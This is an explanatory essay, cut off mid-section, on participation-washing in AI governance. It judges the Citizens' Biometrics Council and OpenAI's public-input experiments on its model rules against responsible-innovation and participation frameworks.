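# Participation-washing: when public engagement on AI does and does not meet responsible innovation's demand for inclusion

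## What does responsible innovation ask of public engagement, and when does engagement become participation-washing?

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is a framework for governing new technology. Its advocates want the people who develop a technology to think ahead about its effects, examine their own assumptions, involve the public, and change course in response to what they learn. The framework took shape in European science policy in the early 2010s, and the European Union made it a cross-cutting theme of Horizon 2020, its research funding programme. Critics accuse an organisation of participation-washing when it presents an activity as shared influence although the participants have little or none, or when it uses their work without consent, credit or pay.

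Both ideas now apply to AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, convened a Citizens' Biometrics Council, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each asked members of the public how AI systems should behave. Judging these efforts requires an account of what public engagement is for and how much power participants must hold before an exercise can honestly be called participation.

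### What RRI expects of innovators

René von Schomberg, an official in the European Commission's research directorate, supplied one of the two definitions of responsible research and innovation (RRI) that later writers usually quote. *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (von Schomberg, 2013) describes RRI as a process in which "societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive to each other", so that the innovation and its products turn out ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. A company that only explains its product until the public accepts it does not meet this definition, because it has not responded to the public. As an example of better practice, von Schomberg cites the chemicals company BASF, which had permission to grow a genetically modified potato from 2010 but gave it up in January 2012 after long consultations with campaign groups. He contrasts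 this with Monsanto, which tried to present Europe with genetically modified soya as an accomplished fact in the mid-1990s.

His chapter also makes a more commercial argument for engagement. The Dutch senate voted down a national system of electronic patient records in 2011, after 15 years and €300 million, because its developers had left privacy until very late. Von Schomberg argues that earlier public engagement would have made the project more successful. He is probably right, but a company could engage the public to reduce the risk of rejection without wanting to share any decisions. Critics of RRI repeatedly raise this motive.

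Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) give the other standard account in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*. They worked it out partly alongside a British research project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Their framework has four dimensions. Anticipation means thinking through possible consequences early. Reflexivity means that researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions and commitments. Inclusion means bringing the public and affected groups into the shaping of an innovation. Responsiveness means being able to change direction based on what the other three reveal.

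Inclusion in this sense takes more than attendance. *Responsible research and innovation and the challenges of co-creation* (Bajmócy and Pataki, 2022) reports that Stilgoe and colleagues want participants to be free to question how the organisers have framed the issue, and even how they have set up the participation. Inclusion also depends on timing. In the geoengineering project, Stilgoe and colleagues found that the elements of responsible innovation were introduced after the funders had committed their money. Members of the public could still have said a good deal about how to do the research, but there was little scope to discuss why anyone should do it or whether it deserved funding.

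Inclusion falls short without responsiveness. It affects what innovators hear, but even if a panel is early, diverse and well run, the people in charge can carry on as planned.

In a consultation, the organiser asks people for their views but keeps the whole decision. Deliberation is structured discussion in which participants receive information, hear from experts and one another, and then give considered views. A citizens' jury is a small, demographically mixed group of the public that deliberates on a question and makes recommendations. A jury can deliberate well and still be part of a consultation, because the organiser may keep the whole decision. The sponsor is the organisation that pays for an exercise and would have to act on its results. The convener designs and runs it, and may be the same organisation as the sponsor.

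### Degrees of power

The usual way to describe how much say participants have predates RRI by four decades. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks participation on eight rungs, by how much power citizens hold over the outcome. It draws on federal programmes for poor American neighbourhoods, one of which Arnstein had advised from inside government.

| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What citizens can do |
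|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Manage the programme themselves |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Hold a majority of the decision-making seats |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate trade-offs with those in power |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Give views, with no assurance that anyone will heed them |
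| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Receive information, usually one way |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Submit to a "cure" for their supposed failings |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Lend their names to plans that officials have made |

The examples in Arnstein's ladder of participation are more useful than its labels. On the bottom rung, members of a neighbourhood council signed a proposal for a new service centre costing $2 million a year, and learned after the ribbon-cutting that it would only refer residents to the same old agencies across town. On the consultation rung, survey after survey "documented" that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. In New Haven, an official told 300 residents at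 a crowded meeting that the meeting itself was an example of participation in planning, then called for a show of hands on each part of a proposal they had not helped to draw up.

Arnstein accepts that consultation can be a legitimate step towards fuller participation, but she calls it a sham when officials offer nothing beyond it. She also acknowledges that her ladder is a simplification, since neither citizens nor officials are a uniform bloc and describing real programmes might take 150 rungs.

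Most participatory work on AI ranks low on her ladder. *Participatory AI* (2025), a paper on Scandinavian approaches to design, cites a study that applied the ladder to recent research and found that most projects inform or consult people. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, cite a survey by Delgado and colleagues of more than 80 papers, which found much the same.

Participation-washing depends on both how much power participants have, which Arnstein's ladder ranks, and what the organiser claimed, so a low rung alone is not enough to establish it. A company that advertises an advisory board as a partnership deceives people, even though the board sits on rung five, one above a questionnaire that is openly presented as a questionnaire and deceives nobody.

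### Participation-washing in machine learning

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, applied the charge of participation-washing to AI as researchers were calling for "more democratic, cooperative, and participatory" systems. They described the same pattern in other fields. Development agencies had manufactured consent among the communities their projects targeted. Companies had used "co-creation" sessions to get product ideas from users. In urban planning, official engagement procedures had often lent legitimacy to unjust plans. Sloane and colleagues sorted participation in machine learning into three forms.

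Participation as work is the form that people notice least. ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind much of modern image recognition, contains photographs by hundreds of thousands of people, which its makers scraped from the web. According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), more than 49,000 paid online workers across 167 countries labelled them. Anyone who solves a picture puzzle to prove that they are human, or whose phone feeds traffic data to Google Maps, also does some of this work, often unknowingly and without pay. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), republishing their paper after two years, added the case of Google's contractors, who gave members of minority groups nominal rewards for selfies and had them sign a consent form. Google's aim of collecting more balanced data was decent, but the people in the pictures had almost no power over the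 terms.

In participation as consultation, designers on short projects ask various groups for their views at some stage, as architects and city planners do in workshops. Sloane and colleagues see a particular danger when cities require these workshops before granting a permit, because the experts can hold one and ignore what participants say. In participation as justice, designers and communities work together in long partnerships, and the community gains some control. Examples include participatory action research, in which the people being studied help run the research, and a tenants' association in Brooklyn that organised against a technology its members thought harmful.

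The next argument is that participation does not keep pace as a machine-learning product spreads. Participation depends on context, because people in a workshop speak about their own circumstances. The product, however, makes money by spreading to new places and uses without a matching rise in cost. In each new setting, what the model learned before needs correcting, and users supply much of the correction by putting up with its errors and giving it more data. A company may well find early consultation worth paying for, but it later expects the product to grow without paying for more. The first participants' contributions therefore have less influence as the product moves further from their circumstances.

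Taken strictly, this does not rule out public participation in a general-purpose model. Sloane and colleagues conclude that a company that wants both scale and meaningful partnership needs "additional inputs of participation" and has to budget for them. They object to participation done only once. A single panel in one country would fail if its answers then governed a product in a hundred others, but repeated exercises with the people affected by each new use might not. *ONION* (2025), a paper on participatory database design, summarises a proposal that divides participation into layers. People can contribute on a specific task at the surface, on the needs of a field such as medicine at a "subfloor", and on general matters at the foundation. The foundation is the awkward layer because it has no particular context to consult people about. Model rules, the written principles by which companies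 such as OpenAI and Anthropic shape their models' behaviour, belong to this layer.

Some of Sloane and colleagues' claims go further than their argument from scale supports. They write that in a corporate setting design justice "can almost be seen as an oxymoron", and in the 2022 version they call participation "necessarily extractive" at the level of machine-learning development. If participation were necessarily extractive, no budget would help, and there would be little point in advising companies how to do better. The claim rests on a separate view of capitalism, which they mostly state rather than defend.

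Their first recommendation to companies is to recognise participation as work by asking users for consent, letting them opt out, and compensating those who contribute. They also accept short consultation where nothing longer is feasible, provided that organisers design it for its context and keep checking that they are getting the right information from the right people. Arnstein judged consultation more harshly. Their last recommendation is that participation as justice be genuine and long-term, because otherwise companies co-opt the language of justice without practising it.

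### What participation is for, and how it becomes a token

How much power participants need depends partly on the purpose of their participation. Birhane and colleagues, most of them at Google or DeepMind, sort these purposes into three overlapping kinds. Organisers may want better data or a more accurate model. They may want to improve the design process by asking customers what they need. Or a community may organise a project around its own aims, which Birhane and colleagues call collective exploration and find rare in AI. The purpose affects what participants are free to refuse. Someone who labels data to make a model more accurate has a fixed task and may never learn what the model does. Customers in a design study can alter features but have no say in whether the product should exist.

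Māori speakers in New Zealand decided how recordings of their language would be used. Over ten days in 2018 they recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech, enough to build speech recognition, and then declined to share the recordings with outside companies because they believed any technology made from them should primarily benefit Māori. Volunteers in Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people who build translation tools for African languages, also ran their own project and voted on its agendas. But running a project doesn't guarantee control over what others do with its results, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could still use Masakhane's published data and keep most of the profit.

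They also set an outer limit. Citizens in a democracy have a right to decide certain matters, and an exercise convened by a private company cannot replace that right, however well the company runs it.

Some RRI practitioners now think that RRI helps produce the empty engagement it was supposed to prevent. In *REALIGN Toolkit*, an open letter by 15 social scientists and technology developers, De Togni, Catanzariti and colleagues (2026) write that public engagement has become a requirement under RRI frameworks. They cite a growing literature in which scholars find that such engagement is often superficial and that its organisers use it mainly to get technologies made and sold. In their own cases, which involve robots for older and disabled people, developers tended to involve the public late and selectively. They write from close experience of this work and do not count how often this happens.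 But a requirement could plausibly lead to empty engagement, because a funder can check that a workshop took place far more easily than whether it made a difference.

Bajmócy and Pataki had made a related complaint four years earlier, that scientists and policymakers invite others to discuss values within boundaries already set for them, but not to make decisions. At one forum on synthetic biology, protesters broke up the debate with a placard that read "Participating is accepting". RRI has no good answer to this objection, because if attendance is later counted as consent, staying away may be the only way to refuse.

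### Washing, weakness and failure

Later writers define participation-washing in different ways. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a study of how AI projects recruit participants, describes methods that benefit designers at the participants' expense and manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions. *ONION* defines it as superficial participation that serves to satisfy legal or public-relations requirements. Birhane and colleagues also include "weakly-executed" efforts, which stretches the term too far. A small charity that runs a clumsy workshop and says plainly what came of it has done weak work but misled no one. If the term covers both that charity and a company that advertises a partnership it never offered, readers can no longer tell from it what the objection is.

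Genuine participation can also fail, because the participants may not agree or a sponsor that meant to act may find that it cannot. Participation-washing, meanwhile, does not require bad motives. Pandey and Saxena argue that public agencies turn engagement into attendance counts and coded comments whatever their officials intend, and that demands to abandon a system are lost in the process because no category fits them. An outsider can check what the sponsor promised, the record of the engagement, and what resulted.

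In a hypothetical case, a water company plans to let a chatbot handle customers who have fallen behind on their bills. It pays 40 customers of different ages and incomes to spend a Saturday with its engineers and a debt adviser. By evening, 34 of them recommend that a member of staff look at each account before it goes to debt collectors.

Suppose the company had told the 34 in its invitation that it wanted their views, that managers would decide, and that it would reply in writing within three months. It then replies, rejecting the recommendation on grounds of cost and giving the figures. This is honest consultation, because nobody misled the 34, but it is weak. Arnstein would still call it tokenism, and the 34 may well be angry.

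Suppose the invitation had said that customers would write the chatbot's rules, but the company never answered the recommendation and launched the service as "designed with our customers". That would be participation-washing, even though the Saturday session was the same. It would also be washing if the company had sent the modest invitation and used the same slogan a year later, because a claim made afterwards counts as much as one made before. The same is true if the company had quietly used recordings of the discussion to train the chatbot. But if the company had committed to adopting anything that three-quarters of the group supported, had begun to do so, and had then run into a legal obstacle that it explained to them, the exercise would have failed without being washing.

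Four questions separate these cases, and they apply equally to the real exercises on AI.

1. Who set the question? Arnstein's mothers chose playgrounds from a list that they could not see. It matters whether participants could widen the question, and above all whether they could say that the system should not exist. Birhane and colleagues put that possibility on their own checklist for organisers.

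2. Who took part, and on what terms? Pay, consent and credit belong here, and so does the use of stand-ins. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families for the risk of child maltreatment, and says that it sought community input through meetings that included six about the project itself. Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents on this and two other American cases and found the county naming staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge as its stakeholders. The families whom it scores appear nowhere as participants. Silence in the documents does not prove that no such parent was in the room, but it does mean that the county's record contains nothing they said.

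3. Who decided? In Oakland, California, the city council may approve surveillance technology only after it has considered the advice of a citizens' privacy commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. The commission still only advises, which would put it on the rung of placation, yet the council cannot lawfully skip it. Even so, a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents from the commission, whose nine volunteers had no full-time staff to chase them.

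4. What changed, and did the organiser report it back? This is the test of responsiveness, and the one for which organisers are worst equipped. Governance frameworks for AI rarely tie community input to changes in a system, according to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which proposes a ledger to record the link. A refusal with reasons can pass in part. A change can also come late and by another route: Detroit renewed a police facial-recognition contract in 2020 over organised opposition, and Pandey and Saxena class the case as participation without consequence. Yet the same campaign led the council to pass an ordinance in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology, with an exception for emergencies that the police themselves define.

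## Did the Citizens' Biometrics Council change how biometric technology is governed?

In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which takes no money from technology companies, set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council, a group of 50 members of the UK public, to deliberate on technologies that identify people from physical features such as faces, voices and fingerprints. Police in London and South Wales had been trying out facial recognition in public places since 2016. The institute had no authority over the police or any company, so the council could affect policy only if someone with authority took up its advice. One regulator took up part of it. The British government now plans a law that resembles what many members wanted, but there is little sign that the council prompted it.

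### Fifty people in Bristol and Manchester

*The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) describes how the institute set out to recruit 60 people, half from around Bristol and half from around Manchester, so that Londoners would not dominate. A market research agency selected them by gender, age, ethnicity, disability, life stage, work, social background, town or country, and attitude to the use of data. The institute paid them for every workshop they attended. Some withdrew when the pandemic came, and the institute recruited a few more. In the end, 50 people attended most of the process.

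Each group was due to meet for three weekends between February and April 2020. By the March lockdown, the Bristol group had finished two and the Manchester group one. The institute postponed the rest until September, when Manchester caught up over Zoom. In October, a series of online sessions of up to two hours replaced the last weekend for both groups. The workshops lasted 60 hours in total.

The institute also wanted to hear from people whom biometric systems often serve badly. Through charities and community groups, it recruited three "Community Voices" groups of seven to twelve people each: one of people from ethnic minorities, one of LGBTQI+ people and one of disabled people. Before the main workshops, the groups met for about two hours to suggest what the Council should discuss, and they met again afterwards to comment on its findings. At least one person from each group also sat on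 the Council. These arrangements did not fully work. Members of the LGBTQI+ group said that the Council had talked more about racial injustice than about prejudice against gay and transgender people, and one observed that some people are uncomfortable with the subject. But they were able to raise this at their second meeting, and the institute published the complaint.

Fourteen speakers gave evidence. They included a campaigner from Big Brother Watch, which opposes police facial recognition, an intelligence officer from the Metropolitan Police, staff from the technology companies Yoti and Digital Barriers, and two former government commissioners for biometrics and surveillance cameras. The police officer and the Yoti executive also sat on the oversight group that advised on balance, alongside Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote the RRI framework. The officer later reviewed the draft report, as did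 Ed Bridges, who had just won a court case against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition.

The institute later said that the Council's members devised the question they answered, "What is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of biometrics?" The institute had chosen the subject, but the question was broad enough for anyone to answer that no use of biometrics was OK. The Council therefore did well on who set the question and who took part.

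### What members recommended

Members wrote their recommendations in small groups, and the institute did not ask the whole Council to agree on them. It published all 30 with only light edits and told readers to treat them as a range of conclusions. Some conflict. The required accuracy is 99% for police uses and 95% elsewhere in one recommendation, and 100% in another. Members had mixed views on crime prevention. Cameras scanning crowds outside a railway station seemed acceptable to one group, but body-worn cameras did not, because of their effect on Black people and other ethnic minorities.

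Many of the recommendations concern law and enforcement. One group outlined a Biometrics Act with annual reviews, prison as a possible penalty, and a responsible "Biometrics Officer" in every company. Another wanted a single independent body to license uses of biometric data and "have some teeth". Others asked for consumers to opt in before a business could use their biometric data, for members of the public to help draw up the law, and for no large-scale rollout until Parliament had legislated.

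Nobody recorded how many members supported each statement. This is a real weakness because a minister or campaigner can pick the statements that suit them and attribute them to the Council. The institute also had to make choices. It grouped the recommendations under three headings (legislation, an oversight body and minimum standards) and suggested it would be "more pragmatic" to strengthen an existing commissioner than to create the new body that several groups had described.

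### The Ryder Review and the Information Commissioner

The Ada Lovelace Institute had meanwhile commissioned a legal review from the barrister Matthew Ryder. Its project page, *The Citizens' Biometrics Council*, said that the Council's recommendations would "be taken forward into the Ryder review". Ryder concluded in 2022 that the legal framework was "not fit for purpose". That summer the institute called for new legislation in its report *Countermeasures*, which drew on Ryder's work, the Council and a survey of 4,000 adults, according to the institute's *Listening to the public* (2023). The institute did use the Council's work, but the evidence for this comes from the institute itself, which convened the Council. Ryder's conclusion hardly depended on the Council's members, since the Court of Appeal had already found "fundamental deficiencies" in the law on police facial recognition in August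 2020, two months before they finished.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, is a better test of the Council's influence. Its staff considered the Council's recommendations while drafting guidance for organisations that use biometric data, and in 2022 they worked with the institute to reconvene the Council. Within 48 hours, 32 of the original members had volunteered, and the budget covered 30 of them at £130 each. In three online evening sessions that November, ICO staff presented their proposals and took questions, and the members discussed the proposals in groups of five or six.

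Members mostly welcomed the proposals, especially on fairness, consent and transparency, but were much less sure that the ICO could enforce them. One called the ICO "pretty toothless", and others thought that a very rich company would treat a fine of several million pounds as a cost of doing business. Some suggested a public register of where organisations use biometrics, or requiring organisations to get a licence before they start. A member whose fingers were not straight asked whether people like them would be left behind as fingerprint readers spread. When the facilitators asked whether binding rules or advisory guidance mattered more, 25 of 29 members chose binding rules.

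The ICO was offering guidance and had no power to change the law, so the institute kept its advice within those limits. It suggested that the ICO use the members' comments to refine the guidance, speak up for the public when government debated legislation, and tell people more about their rights and the action it takes against offenders. It also wanted the ICO to press organisations to offer alternatives to people who cannot or will not use biometrics, and to explain plainly what they collect and how to opt out.

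When the ICO published its draft guidance for consultation in August 2023, it said that the discussions "have helped us in framing what the law expects organisations to do". A public authority was crediting the discussions directly while the text could still change, but it did not name a passage it had written differently because of the members. Hopkins Van Mil, the firm that ran the workshops, made a stronger claim, writing that members "know that what they have said in these workshops will have an influence". That was a lot for a contractor to promise about guidance the ICO would write. A published list of the members' points, with the ICO's answer to each, would have let members check whether they had influenced the guidance.

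### The government's turn

In May 2025 the institute reviewed the law again and found that it was still a patchwork, under which some uses of facial and emotion recognition might be unlawful, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*. By then live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, had grown beyond a small trial without the legislation that some Council members had wanted first. The Metropolitan Police had scanned nearly 800,000 faces since 2020, according to Home Office figures in City AM's *AI watchdog slams government over facial recognition rollout*.

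The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, finally proposed a new law that December. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), officials welcomed three recent reports, but the Council's was not among them. The three were the Ryder Review, the institute's 2025 report and one from the Alan Turing Institute. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) gave other reasons for legislating. Police forces lacked the confidence to use the technology much more widely under the existing rules. Police, regulators, researchers, campaigners and companies had agreed at ministerial roundtables that the law should be clearer. The department was also receiving many letters on the subject and had faced court challenges.

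The ICO supported the change too. *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) welcomed the government's aim of greater clarity but insisted that data protection law stay central. The institute had asked the ICO for this sort of intervention after the 2022 workshops, though the ICO would have had reason to make it anyway.

Ministers announced their decision on 4 November 2026. They promised legislation and a new oversight body in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), and gave further details in its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Several points in the plans are close to what Council members recommended five years earlier.

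| Recommendations by Council members, 2021 | Government plans and actions, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A law on biometrics covering public and private uses | A statutory framework for police and other public bodies, with a separate code for businesses |
| One independent body with "teeth" | A watchdog that absorbs existing oversight roles and, in extreme cases, could seek an injunction against a police force |
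| Remove racial bias before using the technology | Independent tests for bias by age, gender and race |
| No large-scale rollout before legislation | £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans, committed before the new law |
| Members of the public help to write the rules | A public consultation, a survey of 3,920 adults and a dialogue with under-represented groups |

The law does not exist yet. On 17 November, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was still waiting for the government to lay its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable, how the rules would be enforced on businesses, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Council members had asked the ICO much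 the same questions about enforcement and resources in 2022. Meanwhile, the technology continues to spread under rules that its users write. In *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*, McConvey (2026) reported in October that Immigration Enforcement had set its own terms for deploying the technology, including accuracy thresholds and safeguards for watchlists.

### How much credit the Council deserves

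The government would very likely have planned a similar law if the Council's 50 members had never met, because many others were also calling for regulation. Computer Weekly lists two parliamentary committees, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and two former biometrics commissioners among them. One of the committees had asked for a moratorium on live facial recognition in July 2019, before the Council existed. Liberty, the civil rights group that backed Bridges in court, welcomed a dedicated framework in *Facial recognition / ID systems* as something it "has long been calling for". The Home Office denied to Computer Weekly that it had changed its mind.

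The Council members' views may still have reached ministers indirectly, through the institute's later work. But their call for legislation partly repeated what their speakers had told them. Those speakers included Paul Wiles, who had argued as Biometrics Commissioner that the law was out of date, and one member said everyone they had heard from, "without fail", had said "This needs to be sorted." The Council could add evidence of the conditions on which members of the public would accept the technology after spending time considering it. When ministers wanted evidence about the public, however, they turned first to a survey commissioned by the Home Office, in which two in three people supported police use of facial recognition.

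The institute had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019. It then chose the Council's speakers, prepared the evidence and analysed the results, and in the 2021 report it placed its moratorium call beside the members' recommendations as if one supported the other. A sceptic might conclude that the Council's conclusions were never really its own, and the institute's role is a good reason to trust the members' own statements more than its summary of them. But the institute disclosed its position at the start of the report, involved the police and the industry in overseeing the process, and had an outside firm evaluate it. It also published statements that are hard to reconcile with a moratorium, such as one accepting cameras outside a railway station, and reported that members wanted something more than "sweeping bans". A convener that was only looking for support could have left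 these details out.

The objection that the Council lacked power is harder to answer. The institute paid for the Council but could not carry out its recommendations, and nobody who could had promised even to reply to them. On Arnstein's ladder that is consultation, however good the deliberation was. Independence did have an advantage, since a police force paying for its own panel might have asked only how to use facial recognition, not whether to use it. It also left the ICO free to consult the members later, which it did. Yet the ICO could offer them only a say on guidance, while ministers and Parliament kept the decisions that most of them cared about. A legal duty on ministers to consider the members' advice, like the one that binds Oakland's city council, would have strengthened the members' position without giving them the decision.

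None of this makes the Council participation-washing. The institute said it wanted to bring public voices into a debate and inform policymakers, and it did not tell members they would be writing the law. It paid them, published what they said and found them one official audience, the ICO, which responded, if only in general terms. The charge would be fair if ministers now cited the Council as public approval for more facial recognition vans, even though some of its members had asked for the law to come first.

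## Did public input change the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic give their models?

OpenAI and Anthropic write their models' rules, so unlike the Ada Lovelace Institute, they could act directly on what the public told them. Each company asked roughly 1,000 people how a chatbot should behave. OpenAI then clarified its rule on political content, among other changes, but rejected two changes that would have made its rules more permissive, though many participants favoured them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that members of the public had proposed, and later added one principle from that research to the rules for Claude, its commercial model. Staff at both companies made the final decisions.

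### OpenAI's ten experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit organisation offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would try out democratic ways of choosing the rules for AI systems. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and ultimately decides on an outcome. But the company warned that participants' decisions would not be binding on it, "at least for now", and that the answers mattered less than better methods of reaching them.

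OpenAI supplied eight questions, and teams could add their own. OpenAI's questions included whether AI assistants should offer people emotional support and whom an image generator should depict when a user asks only for "a CEO". All eight concerned how models behave, because OpenAI could test an altered model against the original. The company accepted that a democratic process could also deal with matters such as the distribution of AI's benefits, but the grants did not cover these. It named participation-washing as a danger and asked applicants to guard against it.

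Nearly 1,000 applicants sought OpenAI grants for work on democratic input to AI. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance picked ten teams, each of which had to involve at least 500 people and report within about three months. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises the teams' findings.

The Collective Dialogues team looked for policies that people on opposing sides could support. More than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans alike supported each guideline that the American participants produced, including those on vaccine information. But in each session, a few people thought it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and a majority vote left them with rules they strongly opposed.

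A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, held discussion groups online and in person. It had trouble transcribing them because speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper performed poorly on Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. Another team, Inclusive.AI, gave participants voting tokens to spread across several statements, which let them show how strongly they felt about each.

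OpenAI learned that public views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most struggled to reach people with limited access to digital technology. A single online survey would therefore be a poor basis for lasting rules. Participants in the Collective Dialogues apparently wanted a more regular process, since 85% on average backed a clause requiring their chosen policy to be updated as AI changed.

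Up to this point the programme was research on method, as OpenAI had said. But in January 2024 the company said it was forming a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for "collecting and encoding public input on model behavior", and promised to run pilots that used the grant teams' prototypes to steer its models.

### A thousand people rank some answers

Within about a year, OpenAI reported that the new work had influenced the Model Spec, its published rules for its models. When it released a new version in February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and examples of model behaviour. It wrote that their views had "directly informed some modifications".

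OpenAI published a larger account, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. For the study, it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts, prepared by OpenAI, on questions where people might reasonably want different answers, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and gave their reasons. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

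OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Model Spec and rank the same four answers the way the Spec seemed to require. The participants did not review the Spec themselves. On average, they agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

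The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from what the model had learned about people rather than from the Spec. The Spec is also vague in places, and another model might interpret it differently. And because OpenAI chose the prompts, the figure covers only the disagreements the company thought to test.

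OpenAI turned the rankings into proposed rules in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, suggested amendments and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments. The researcher caught things the model missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read responses from millions of people.

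OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and product changes already under way. The company had said in advance that it would be less likely to change rules that ranked higher in its hierarchy of instructions.

### What OpenAI accepted and refused

One of the adopted changes concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the old and new wording. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new one allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of which politician, party or campaign it concerns. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The amendment made the rule clearer without obviously permitting much that was forbidden before.

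OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that would have gone further. Many participants wanted models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, and a large share wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and put off erotica until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports that OpenAI adopted neither proposal.

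OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. A participant who likes a tailored speech is judging a single speech, while the danger is that a campaign could send a different one to each of a million voters. But the participants never had a chance to consider this. OpenAI acknowledges that they judged answers in isolation, and that they judged erotica, for instance, without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. They also did not hear from one another. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same data, reports that no participant saw the criteria that others had written. OpenAI could have explained the risk of mass targeting and asked people again, since it had paid ten teams to work out how to hold such discussions.

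It also never showed participants the final proposals, and it accepts that its interpretation "may not perfectly match their intent". Showing them the proposals would have been easy, since 685 of the original participants came back for Hitzig and colleagues' follow-up study.

Later events offer little more evidence that public input changed the rules. OpenAI forbids political campaigns from using its models for "individualized or segmented campaign messages", even if a person checks each message before it goes out. The company did say in October 2025 that it would allow erotica in ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision against critics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). But according to OwnYourAI, the participants who supported allowing erotica were agreeing with a position OpenAI already held.

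OpenAI reported back more fully than the ICO did to the Citizens' Biometrics Council. It released the participants' responses, described its method and gave reasons for the changes it refused to make.

### Later versions of the Model Spec

The follow-up study by Hitzig and colleagues, published in January 2026, was again research on method. They turned participants' comments into criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts, then tested the criteria on 982 people, including some new participants. When the criteria favoured one of two answers, a participant preferred that answer a little over 60% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues offered the data as a tool for studying disagreement and diagnosing how models behave, and stressed that the criteria represented the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

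In March, OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. The company wrote that many changes since 2024 came from public feedback, which it received through feedback forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". That is plausible, but sending a complaint through a form gives a person no power over the final text.

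There is no clear evidence that a public exercise shaped the next big revision, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the reorganisation of the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, as a response to models that are more capable and take more consequential actions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Spec similar to the old in philosophy and practice, but thought it a mistake to drop or cut back guidance such as "love humanity". OpenAI asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), but it had already published the new version.

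### A constitution by public vote

Anthropic's experiment gave participants more control over the text. It used Constitutional AI, a way of training a model on a list of written principles called a constitution. The model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as the less harmful one. Further training on many such choices makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. Because the constitution is in ordinary language, people without technical training can help write it.

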